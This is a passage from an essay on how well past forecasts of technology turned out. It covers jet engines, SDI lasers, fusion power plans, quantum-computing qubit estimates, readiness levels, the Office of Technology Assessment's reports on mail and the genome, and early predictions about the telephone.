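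In August 1940, two months after the committee reported, Northrop Aircraft offered the Navy a gas turbine to drive a propeller. Northrop expected the engine to weigh about 2,500 lb and produce 2,000 horsepower, or 1.25 lb per horsepower, and guaranteed no more than 2 lb per horsepower. That was only a proposal, but in May 1941 Whittle's W.1 engine powered the first flight of a British jet aircraft. Young says the W.1 weighed 623 lb and produced almost 1,000 lb of thrust. At 375 mph, a pound of thrust delivers one horsepower, so if the engine kept most of its thrust at that speed, it weighed less than a pound per horsepower.

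### Newcomb's flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, made a different mistake. In articles from 1901 and 1903, he argued that large flying machines were at a hopeless disadvantage. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much weight.

The arithmetic is correct, but lift also increases with the square of the speed, so a machine that flies 41% faster can support twice the weight on each square foot of wing. Newcomb also considered only a larger machine that was an exact copy of the smaller one, though a builder could use a lighter frame or a better engine. From that one case he concluded that no possible combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. The Wright brothers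 flew in December 1903, and in October 1905 they covered 24 miles in one flight, using only known materials and forces.

### Lasers against missiles

Some negative verdicts have proved correct. In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. One idea was to destroy the missiles with lasers or particle beams in the few minutes while their engines were still burning. The American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, commissioned an expert study of these directed-energy weapons and published it in 1987.

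The group found that most of the crucial parts needed to improve by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Chemical lasers needed at least 100 times more power, without spoiling the beam. Excimer lasers, which produce short ultraviolet pulses, needed at least 10,000 times more energy in each pulse. Accelerators for particle beams needed 100 times more voltage. All these improvements had to work together in one system. The group concluded that there was not enough information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that finding out would take a decade or more of intensive research even in the best circumstances.

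Nearly forty years later, no country is known to have a laser in orbit that can destroy missiles as they rise. The closest attempt was the American Airborne Laser, a chemical laser of about a megawatt carried in a Boeing 747. It destroyed a ballistic missile in a 2010 test, but Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had said in 2009 that a useful weapon would need a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful. The government cancelled the programme after spending more than $5 billion.

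Lasers have entered military service for much easier work. The US Navy has one of at least 60 kW on a destroyer, and at the end of 2025 Israel's armed forces received Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kW for use against rockets, mortar shells and drones. These targets are only a few kilometres away, and distance matters a great deal because every beam spreads. Even with perfect optics, the spot of light has a diameter of about

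2.44 × wavelength × distance/mirror diameter

Lasers' success against drones doesn't contradict the physicists of 1987, because those lasers work at much shorter range. A 2.7-micrometre chemical laser with a 10-metre mirror would make a spot about 2 metres wide at 3,000 km, while a 1-micrometre laser with a 30-centimetre mirror makes a spot about 4 cm wide at 5 km. The first spot has more than 2,000 times the area of the second, so the first laser would need more than 2,000 times the power to heat each square centimetre equally fast.

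The absence of orbital lasers doesn't prove them impossible either, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the United States turned to other kinds of missile defence. The group's more modest judgement, that the gaps were very large and would take at least a decade of work to assess, has held up.

### A law, a measurement or a design

These cases suggest examining any claim that a machine is impossible by asking whether each step of the argument rests on a law of nature, a measured quantity or one particular design.

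If a step in a calculation rests on a law of nature, it limits every machine to which the law applies. The formula for propulsive efficiency follows from the conservation of momentum and energy, so no inventor could avoid it. Whittle's engine obeyed it too, and its slower jet and higher flying speed made it more efficient. Similarly, engineers can reduce the spread of a laser beam with a bigger mirror or a shorter wavelength, but they cannot eliminate it.

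A step in a calculation that relies on a measured quantity, such as a compressor's efficiency or an engine's weight, holds only until someone improves that quantity. The size of the gap between the measured value and the required one doesn't reliably predict how long that will take. Engineers went from turbines weighing 13 lb per horsepower to the W.1 within a year of the Academy's report, but they still have not built the lasers that missile defence would have needed. The turbine figure came from industrial machines that nobody had tried to make light enough to fly, whereas the laser figures came from a field in which well-funded teams had been trying to increase the power for years. So it also helps to ask whether anyone has seriously tried to improve the quantity for this purpose, and whether a law of nature limits how far it can improve.

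An argument that assumes one design can rule out only that design. Buckingham's argument relied on the conservation laws, the measured fuel consumption of engines, and a compressor driven by pistons. Its conclusion therefore applied only to jets with piston compressors, at the speeds he had calculated.

Arthur C. Clarke, who had proposed the communications satellite in 1945, sorted such mistakes differently in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Newcomb was one of his examples. In a "failure of imagination", the known facts are right, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow for that possibility.

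The failure of nerve helps explain what happened at NACA. Buckingham's table showed the jet catching up as speed increased, and Reid had noted the exception for fast military aircraft, but for a decade nobody there extended the trend to 500 mph. The three-way test does not reveal a failure of imagination. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". He was thinking of experiments that fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. The test would have shown that his argument covered only that method, but it could not have revealed the chain reaction in uranium, because scientists did not discover fission until December 1938.

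Clarke's two labels are hard to apply in advance. In 1987 a supporter of missile defence could have accused the physicists of a failure of nerve, but the label alone would not have shown who was right. Under the three-way test, the two sides would at least have argued about the power of the lasers, which both could measure.

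## Could the bottlenecks have been seen in advance?

Few physicists doubt that fusion power and quantum computing are possible, but by late 2026 nobody had built a fusion power station or a quantum computer that could break ordinary encryption. Physicists knew by the late 1950s what conditions a fusion reactor had to reach, and by the late 1990s they had proved that a quantum computer could work even if its parts made errors. Researchers in both fields listed the obstacles they expected early on, so we can compare their lists with what has delayed the work.

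### What a fusion reactor has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining two light nuclei, most easily those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of about 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it loses heat quickly. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's atomic laboratory at Harwell, calculated how dense and how well insulated the plasma had to be.

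In its modern form, the calculation compares the heat that fusion adds to each cubic metre of plasma with the heat that leaks out. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes with four-fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which stays and heats the plasma. If there are *n* nuclei per cubic metre, half of each kind, this heating is ¼*n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*. Here ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature, and *E* is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma contains heat of 3*nT*, where *T* is the temperature in units of energy, and loses it over a typical time *τ*, called the confinement time. Ignoring losses by radiation, the plasma keeps itself hot if

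*n* × *τ* ≥ 12*T*/(⟨*σv*⟩*E*)

At 170 million °C, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A machine that holds the plasma with magnets might have 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer than the molecules in ordinary air, so it would need a confinement time of about two seconds. A laser can compress a fuel pellet so densely that less than a nanosecond is enough.

Designers can therefore trade density against confinement time, but Wurzel and Hsu warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) that neither can make up for a low temperature. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), they call Lawson's criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes a commercial power source. The criterion sets a target for the plasma, but it doesn't cover the wall around it, the supply of tritium or the cost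 of the electricity.

### Five budgets, five dates

In July 1976, with the oil crisis still a recent memory, American officials published a plan for getting from laboratory experiments to a demonstration power station. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) offered five programmes, called Logics, and tied the date of the power station to the money:

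| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: level research | possibly never | not fixed |
| II: moderately expanding | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | about 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners treated Logic III as their reference case. Its leading design was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma away from the walls. They planned for a test reactor at Princeton, the TFTR, to burn deuterium and tritium from 1981, followed by two larger machines and then the demonstration reactor.

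From 1978 to 1998, Congress provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of what Logic III required, based on the yearly figures in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). Spending roughly matched Logic II for two years and then fell behind it. In 1998, when the demonstration reactor was due, Congress provided about $99 million in 1978 dollars instead of the planned $654 million. Dean, who chaired the planning in 1976, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that a 1980 law set a similar goal of $20 billion over 20 years, but that the government never carried it out and built no major new magnetic machine after the TFTR.

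The 1998 date was therefore a conditional assessment whose condition failed, so it can't be scored as a plain miss. Parts of the plan did receive funding, though, and those can be checked. The TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half late. It easily beat its temperature goal of 60 to 120 million °C, reaching more than 460 million. But it did not run its most important experiment, burning a full mixture of deuterium and tritium, until December 1993, far later than planned.

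Dean thinks that a compact tokamak proposed around 1990 would probably have ignited by 2004 if the government had built it. That looks optimistic, because two fusion projects that did get funding have run far behind schedule. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at fuel pellets, belongs to the nuclear weapons programme and had much steadier support. In 2004 Dean reported that its builders aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. They succeeded on 5 December 2022, about twelve years late. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, was supposed to be complete in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), it will not be fully operational until 2039 and will cost about twice the original estimate of $10 billion.

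These delays suggest that full funding would have brought fusion power closer but probably would not have delivered it by 1998. The planners of 1976 made only a small allowance for disappointing results. If the physics and engineering of tokamaks both proved only fair, and another large experiment was needed first, they expected the demonstration reactor in 2005. If the physics proved poor, they planned to reassess the tokamak in 1982 and gave no date for a demonstration reactor.

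### Where fusion stood in 2026

The best measure of progress is the gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. JET, in Britain, has held the tokamak record since 1997, with a gain of about two-thirds. In 2023 it released 69 megajoules, more than any earlier magnetic experiment, but at a gain of 0.37. The December 2022 shot in California had a gain of 1.5, and Wurzel and Hsu report a gain of 4.13 for another in April 2025.

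Those two figures count only the laser light that hit the target. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver roughly two, so even the 2025 shot released energy equal to about 3% of the electricity used. A power station would need far more efficient lasers and might have to fire them ten times a second, each time at a new, precisely made pellet.

Private fusion companies have raised billions of dollars, and most of the 53 that answered a 2025 industry survey expect a commercially viable plant by 2035. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims for a gain above one in 2027. *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy published a road map in June 2026 for commercial fusion within a decade, while the government proposed cutting the fusion budget by about $40 million.

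### What the planners named and missed

The 1976 plan lists 21 problems that had to be solved before a demonstration reactor could run. The Department of Energy's latest list has six: structural materials, the surfaces that face the plasma, confinement, the tritium fuel cycle, the blanket (the layer around the plasma that captures the heat and breeds tritium from lithium), and the engineering of the whole plant. All six appear in the 1976 plan, sometimes under other names.

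But a list of 21 problems that includes economics, maintenance and "balance of plant" could hardly leave much out. To identify a bottleneck, the planners would have had to say which problem would take longest. They came closest with materials research, which they called a "long lead-time activity" that might require inventions. They planned to complete an Intense Neutron Source at Los Alamos in 1981, for $25.4 million, to find out how fusion neutrons damage metals. The government never finished it. Half a century later, researchers still have no neutron source that can expose materials to what they would endure in a fusion power station, and structural materials come first on the department's list.

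Most of the surprises came within problems that the planners had named. They knew they could not yet predict how well a bigger, hotter tokamak would hold its heat, but no list drawn up in 1976 could have included two findings from the early 1980s. Experimenters found that the harder they heated the plasma, the faster its heat escaped. In 1982 a German team accidentally discovered a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled the confinement time.

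### Why quantum computers need so many qubits

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that such a machine could quickly find the factors of very large numbers. RSA encryption, which protects much of the world's data, depends on this being too hard for ordinary computers. A standard RSA key uses a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits.

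Physicists saw almost at once that errors would be the obstacle, because large calculations take so many operations. Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls all disturb qubits. Even in good modern hardware, an operation goes wrong about once in a thousand times, and factoring a 2048-bit number takes billions of operations. Drexler's factories faced the same difficulty with a million chemical steps. An ordinary computer can protect data by copying it, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. In 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called a large quantum computer the experimenter's nightmare.

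By then Shor had found a way around the ban on copying. His 1995 code spreads one qubit's information over nine, so that a machine can detect and repair an error without reading the information. Over the next two years several groups proved that if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold, adding more qubits can make the protected "logical" qubit as reliable as anyone likes. These proofs were both an argument that quantum computing was feasible and an unusually precise statement of the bottleneck. Engineers had to get the error rate below the threshold and then build enough qubits.

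The threshold depends on the code, and is about 1% for the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid. A bigger grid corrects more errors, and a grid of width *d* uses about 2*d*² physical qubits. In 2024 Google's Willow chip gave the first clear demonstration that this code works as the theory predicts. As the researchers increased the width from 3 to 5 to 7, the error rate of one logical qubit fell by a factor of 2.14 at each step, to about 1.4 in a thousand per cycle of error correction.

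That is still far from what factoring needs. A run would last for tens of billions of cycles and use more than a thousand logical qubits, so the error rate has to fall by another factor of about a trillion. If each step cuts the error rate by a factor of 2.14, this takes 37 more steps and a grid 81 qubits wide, or about 13,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Better hardware would greatly reduce that number. If it cut the error rate tenfold at each step, 12 steps and about 1,900 physical qubits per logical qubit would be enough.

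### The shrinking estimates

In 2012 a leading estimate was that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced this to 20 million. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, an error rate of one in a thousand and a cycle time of one microsecond. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) kept those assumptions and reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week.

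Most of the saving came from better algorithms and more compact storage. By the formula in the 2019 paper, the calculation needs about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive kind of operation. The 2025 version needs 1,399 logical qubits but 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million, so much of the reduction in hardware was offset by a longer running time. The reduction is still a gain, because a machine that can run for a week is probably much easier to build than one twenty times as large. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum published a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, but its codes require connections between distant qubits.

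Forecasters who identified error correction as the bottleneck in quantum computing were right, but its overhead fell a thousandfold in thirteen years, and that fall didn't depend on better hardware. Anyone who extrapolated only the number of qubits on a chip would have missed this part of the progress.

The US National Academies' 2019 report *Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects* judged it "highly unexpected", given the state of the field and recent rates of progress, that anyone would build a quantum computer able to break 2048-bit RSA within the next decade. The report said that breaking even a 1024-bit key would take a machine more than 100,000 times larger than those of the time, with error rates about a hundred times lower.

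The forecast runs until about 2029, so it is too early to score, but no quantum computer had broken such a key by late 2026. Quantinuum's Helios, one of the most accurate machines in service, has 98 physical qubits. Quantinuum has combined them into 48 logical qubits, but with much weaker protection against errors than factoring requires. Gidney's estimate of a million qubits is about 10,000 times what Helios has, and the more speculative design needs about 1,000 times as many. The Academies will probably turn out to be right, but by a smaller margin than they could have expected, because estimates of the number of qubits needed have fallen.

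### How engineers grade the parts

The planners of 1976 sorted the tests of each fusion component into four classes, from early tests to full-scale prototypes. In the 1980s, NASA introduced a finer version of the same idea, the technology readiness level. Reviewers first list the essential components that are new or that designers want to use in a new way. For each one, they ask what engineers have tested, and where. A rough version that works on a laboratory bench is at level 4. If it works in conditions like those of its intended use, it reaches level 5, and a prototype of the whole subsystem tested in such conditions reaches level 6. For a spacecraft, level 7 requires a prototype in space.

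A technology's readiness level holds only for a given use. SBFI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a Swiss government guide, defines the levels for a specific system, application and operational environment. A valve that has worked for years in Earth orbit is at level 9 there, but a designer who wants to use it in the heat of Venus has to start from a much lower level.

Low grades are associated with larger cost increases. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compared the development costs of major weapons programmes with their first full estimates. Costs had risen by an average of 4.8% in programmes that began with mature technologies, which the GAO normally defines as level 7 or above, and by 34.9% in programmes that began with immature ones. Immature technologies may not have caused all of the difference, because programmes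 that rely on them are probably more ambitious in other ways too.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, examined delays in 28 NASA programmes. They measured how far each one overran, as a percentage of the time first planned:

| Readiness level at the start | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
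| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

A programme that began at level 4 with a five-year schedule would therefore take almost nine years on average. The largest change is between levels 5 and 6, when engineers first test a prototype of a whole subsystem in realistic conditions. But there were only about six programmes at each level. At every level, including 4, at least one finished almost on time, while the worst overran by roughly two and a half times the average. The GAO had claimed that there was "no way to estimate" how long a satellite would take while its critical technologies were still at an early stage. Dubos and his colleagues could offer an average, but programmes varied so much that the GAO was nearly right about any single one.

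Their way of grading a whole programme is also badly suited to finding a bottleneck. They averaged the levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounded down. Suppose a component at level 3 accounts for 2% of the budget and everything else is at level 8. The average is 7.9, which they would round down to 7, although the spacecraft can't fly until the level 3 component works. Dubos and colleagues argue that components with a small share of the budget are either unimportant or already mature. That is often true, but a manager looking for a bottleneck needs to find the exceptions, which means checking the lowest level rather than the average.

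### Where the grades mislead

Even the lowest grade is a poor guide to how the parts will work together. In January 2007 reviewers found that the new technologies for NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had reached level 6. NASA planned to launch the telescope in 2013, but it didn't launch until December 2021. Managers had set aside too little money for problems. Later, a cleaning solvent damaged valves, and fasteners came loose in a vibration test. ITER lost years partly because large steel sections did not fit together as planned and cooling pipes cracked, even though welding and pipework would get high marks in any readiness review.

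The people who assign the grades may also want the project to go ahead. The 1976 plan scheduled a review of tokamaks for 1979, to be run by the office that wanted to build the next machine. The review would rate the physics and the engineering as good, fair or poor, and these ratings would determine which machine was built. Terms such as "relevant environment" are also open to interpretation, and when funding depends on reaching level 6, a manager has an incentive to call a test chamber relevant. Independent reviewers reduce this problem, but they often have to rely on the project's own engineers to explain the tests.

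Someone may also find a route that avoids the weakest part of the design under review, as Hughes did with its lighter satellite and the Manhattan Project did with plutonium, which the MAUD report had dismissed. In fusion, the planners of 1976 listed superconducting magnets among their 21 problems, but a new family of superconductors, discovered in 1986, can produce much stronger fields. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. Commonwealth's test reactor is designed for a field 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, which would multiply the power per cubic metre by about 28, so its plasma can be roughly a fortieth of the size. If it works, a review of ITER's design would have been a poor guide to when a tokamak would first produce more energy than it absorbed. However, the new magnets don't protect the wall,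 which has to survive more intense heat and neutrons in a smaller machine.

### Predicting a delay without its cause

Reference-class forecasting predicts how far a project will overrun without examining its parts. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each one overran its estimate, and applies the same spread of overruns to the new project. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar ones turned out. The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. Planners of a new railway had to add 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

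This approach works well for failures that a readiness review misses, such as the solvent or the cracked pipes. Nobody has to foresee them, because past projects had their own accidents and the average already includes those. An enthusiastic manager also has less influence over the forecast, except when choosing which projects to compare. But the forecast doesn't show what to fix. In 2004, a forecaster could have used the record of large scientific projects to predict that the National Ignition Facility would be late, but would have had to study the pellets to work out that they were not imploding evenly enough.

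The method is weakest for machines that nobody has built, such as fusion power stations, because it is unclear which projects resemble them. Projects that never finish are also a problem because they have no completion date to include in the average. The US government spent $372 million on a large fusion machine of another type, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, and closed it in 1986 before it had run any experiments. An average of only completed projects would leave it out and understate the field's delays.

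The two methods work better together. The NASA figures are in effect a reference class sorted by readiness, and a forecaster could apply them to the fusion companies' hopes for 2035. If the companies' 2025 plans slip by 78%, as plans for the least mature spacecraft did, ten years become almost eighteen and the date moves to about 2043. Even that may be too early, because a power station needs a tritium-breeding blanket. Nobody has yet run one in a working fusion machine, so that part may still be below readiness level 4.

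## Did official assessments foresee the effects of new technologies?

From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study how new technologies would affect society. It issued about 750 reports and shorter papers, many of them about effects on jobs, public services or the law. Predictions about effects take longer to check than predictions about dates or bottlenecks, but some of these reports are now more than forty years old.

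### How the office worked

Congressional committees asked for the studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which to approve. OTA's staff then recruited an advisory panel, hired contractors and sent drafts to outside reviewers, but OTA alone was responsible for the text. Most reports set out options for Congress without recommending one.

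The Office of Technology Assessment's *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982) followed this pattern. The House committee in charge of the Post Office wanted to know how electronic messages and payments would affect the mail and the people who delivered it. The panel included a former vice president of a postal union, an executive of the clothing chain Gap, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, and Paul Baran, an inventor of packet switching, which the internet uses. The staff built computer models, ran them under different assumptions, and described six roles the Postal Service could play, from delivering printed copies of electronic messages to sending messages electronically itself.

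People judged the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mostly on whether it was useful. The Congressional Research Service lists critics' complaints that the reports took too long, cost too much, showed bias and duplicated other agencies' work, but none about accuracy. OTA's admirers didn't cite accuracy either. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the introduction to OTA's online archive, describes the agency's legacy as the laws it influenced and the contacts it built between legislators and scientists. No one seems to have published a systematic comparison of OTA's projections with what happened. Scoring two reports shows what such a comparison would involve, but can't replace it.

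### Electronic mail and the Postal Service

OTA's staff divided the mail into types, such as bills, advertising and letters between households, and estimated how much of each could move to electronic systems. They assumed the electronic share would follow an S-shaped curve. For correspondence within a company, they expected this share to reach 5% in 1983 and 75% in 1996. The ratio of electronic to paper messages would therefore rise by about 36% a year, from 1:19 to 3:1.

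They distinguished two kinds of electronic mail. In one, a computer sends the message to a post office, which prints and delivers it. The other is electronic from sender to recipient, like modern email. Only the second kind, together with electronic payments, would take work away from letter carriers. The main projection assumed that the total number of messages would grow by 2% a year, and the staff then changed one assumption at a time. The last row of the table comes from USPS's *Pieces of Mail Handled, Number of Post Offices, Income, and Expenses* (2026).

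| Scenario | Pieces delivered in 1990 (billions) | Pieces delivered in 2000 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages grow by 3% a year | 134 | 111 |
| Printed electronic mail creates as much new mail as it replaces | 127 | 102 |
| Electronic payments grow half as fast | 120 | 100 |
| All-electronic mail comes three years later | 123 | 99 |
| Main projection | 118 | 89 |
| All-electronic mail comes three years earlier | 109 | 81 |
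| Private firms deliver their own printed electronic mail | 109 | 75 |
| Messages grow by 1% a year | 104 | 71 |
| Publishers and advertisers turn to private delivery | 99 | 63 |
| **Actual** | **166** | **208** |

Actual mail volume in 2000 was almost twice the highest projection. Even in 1985, three years after the report, the Postal Service handled 140 billion pieces, compared with a highest projection of 125 billion. OTA expected volume to peak within ten years and to fall below its 1981 level of 110 billion during the 1990s. Volume peaked at 213 billion in 2006 and first fell below the 1981 level in 2025.

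OTA expected electronic systems to spread sooner than they did, and it also underestimated how fast mail would grow without them. With 2% growth and no losses to electronic systems, the Postal Service would have handled about 160 billion pieces in 2000. The growth assumption therefore accounts for at least 47 billion pieces, or 40%, of the main projection's shortfall of 119 billion. Mail had grown by an average of 4.2% a year from 1977 to 1981, but OTA's staff thought that even 4% was unlikely to last. It grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2000, faster than OTA assumed in its most optimistic scenario, even before subtracting any losses.

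First-class mail, which includes most letters and bills, rose from 61 billion pieces in 1981 to 104 billion in 2000, according to USPS (2026). All other mail, largely advertising, more than doubled, from about 49 billion pieces to 104 billion. Computers probably helped, because they made it cheap for companies to keep customer lists and print personalised letters. OTA's staff had considered that printed electronic mail might create new traffic, but otherwise treated computers as a replacement for the post. They had some warning, since bulk advertising mail had grown by about 36% in the previous five years, according to their own figures.

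The main projection by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was that first-class mail would fall to 45 billion pieces by 2000. Actual volume did not fall to about that level until 2024, when it was 44 billion. OTA correctly identified the kind of mail that would decline most, but expected the decline about 25 years too soon.

The jobs forecast was wrong in the same way. OTA expected the Postal Service to need 20 to 25% fewer workers in 2000 than the 667,000 it had in 1980. GAO's *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force*, published a year before OTA's forecast, also said that the workforce could shrink significantly. But USPS's *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926* lists 788,000 career employees for 2000, 18% more than in 1980, though this excludes temporary staff. By 2025 the number had fallen to 531,000.

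OTA did better on the Postal Service's own electronic mail. In January 1982 the service launched E-COM, which printed and delivered messages that companies sent by computer. The electronics company RCA had estimated that such mail would reach 25 billion pieces a year in about two decades. OTA thought this was too high and suggested planning for 7 to 17 billion. It also noted that private firms were putting most of their research into all-electronic mail. E-COM customers had to send at least 200 messages at a time, none longer than two pages (The Postal Record, *E-COM*, 2023). OTA was right to doubt RCA's estimate, but its own figure was also billions too high, since the Postal Service closed E-COM in 1985.

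The report's account of the financial danger has held up best. Letter carriers must visit every address however little mail they bring, so a fall in volume raises the cost of each piece. The Postal Service had 84 million delivery points in 1980 and now has about 170 million addresses, which receive on average half as much mail each. Sanders (2026), in *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery*, reports that the Postal Service lost $6.5 billion in its latest financial year and that the Postmaster General, David Steiner, warned of "drastic changes" in the number of post offices. Steiner also blamed pension costs, so electronic mail is not the only cause.

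FedTech's *The Postal Service's 30-Year Relationship with Email* (2013) credits the government with having known for at least 30 years that email would disrupt the post. OTA's report did get the direction right, but a manager who used its figures to plan for the year 2000 would have had far too few people and sorting machines. OTA did warn that its models assumed a future without surprises and that the exact numbers could mislead. It also noted that studies from the late 1970s had wrongly expected mail to start falling in the early 1980s. Fred Wood, who directed OTA's study, had co-written one of those earlier studies.

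### The human genome

In 1988 biologists were arguing about whether to sequence the human genome, which meant determining the order of all three billion chemical "letters" in human DNA. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) told Congress in *Mapping Our Genes* (1988) that this was the most contentious of several projects, and that databases, better instruments and maps for locating genes were worth having in any case. OTA left open whether anyone should sequence the whole genome, and thought the answer would probably have to wait for pilot projects on other organisms and small parts of human chromosomes.

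Experts at an OTA workshop estimated that the main genome projects would cost $45 to $50 million a year at first, rising to $200 to $250 million over five years. A 1989 article in The Scientist, *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership*, put that year's funding at $53 million and the expected total at about $3 billion. The Human Genome Project formally began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished in 2003, two years early. It cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, or roughly $210 million a year.

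The cost estimate was very good, but it was also partly a budget. Two scientific advisory groups had recommended $200 million a year, and Congress provided close to that. Producing the sequence with this money was the more impressive success. The finishing date depends on what counts as finished, because the 2003 version left out about 8% of the genome, which other researchers completed only in 2022. The fifteen-year schedule was the agencies' forecast, not OTA's.

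OTA gave the number of human genes as 50,000 to 150,000, the usual estimate at the time. Humans actually have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The whole field made the same mistake, and even the geneticists who bet on the number in the early 2000s guessed too high.

OTA was modest about the effects. According to *Mapping Our Genes. Genome Project*, a summary published at the time, it saw the immediate goal as making tools and laying a foundation for understanding human genetics in the 21st century. That is largely what happened. The cost of sequencing one person's genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later, and geneticists everywhere use the databases. President Clinton promised much more in 2000, saying the work would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases, but medicine has changed more slowly than that. Some biologists had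 also feared that a big sequencing effort would deprive small laboratories of funding, but the project never took more than a few per cent of the federal budget for medical research.

OTA had an easier task here than with the mail. The main users of the new tools would be geneticists, who were already asking for them, and the government would pay. The future of the mail depended on what millions of companies and households would choose to send.

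### Who foresaw the telephone?

Pool, who sat on the mail panel, had already studied predictions about the telephone with his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They collected predictions made from its invention in 1876 until about 1940 and compared them with what happened. Pool called the resulting book, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), a retrospective technology assessment.

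Some of the best predictions came from people building a business around the technology. In March 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors that cables under the streets or overhead would link houses, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. He also expected wires between cities to let people in distant parts of the country talk. At the time, most telephones joined two fixed points, and the first commercial exchange was two months old. Americans could call from coast to coast by 1915.

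In 1879 William Preece, the chief electrician of the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Preece understood the equipment as well as almost anyone, but his employer ran the telegraph, and he compared the telephone with services that people already bought. Bell and his backers had to work out who would pay for a new service. Pool concluded that good forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of the market. To predict a telephone in every house, they had to know that a voice could travel along a wire and also consider what a line would cost and what a household would pay.

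Bell's group could also make its own predictions come true, and did so by building exchanges and renting telephones to households. Its correct predictions are therefore weaker evidence of foresight than the same predictions from a bystander would be.

People in the telephone industry were worse at predicting the telephone's effects on society than its effects on business. John Carty, the chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, argued sensibly in 1908 that skyscrapers depended on the telephone, since without it messengers would fill the lifts. He also hoped that a worldwide telephone system would join all peoples in one brotherhood. The telephone helped companies to pack their offices into tall buildings in city centres, but it also helped them to put factories and homes far away, so a forecaster who predicted either effect alone would have been partly right.

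Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, applied Pool's approach to the internet with a dozen of their students. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future? (2018)* recounts how the historian Jill Lepore looked back at a collection of essays from 1968 about the year 2018. She found that inventors had built most of the expected machines, but that most of these had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly expected people to send pictures and text and to operate distant computers over a network almost as widespread as the telephone, but admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world.

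Lepore counted Pool among the more prescient contributors. Pool expected that a researcher at a computer would be able to combine people's shopping, school and social security records, and he left open whether the law would allow it. He was predicting what the technology would let people do, which is much easier than predicting what they will choose to do with it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge objected to technology assessment because he thought people can't reliably identify a technology's harms until it has spread. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that this creates a dilemma, because by then companies have built factories, workers have learned trades and customers depend on the product, so any change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, whose members thought the most serious problem was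 dust from untarred roads.

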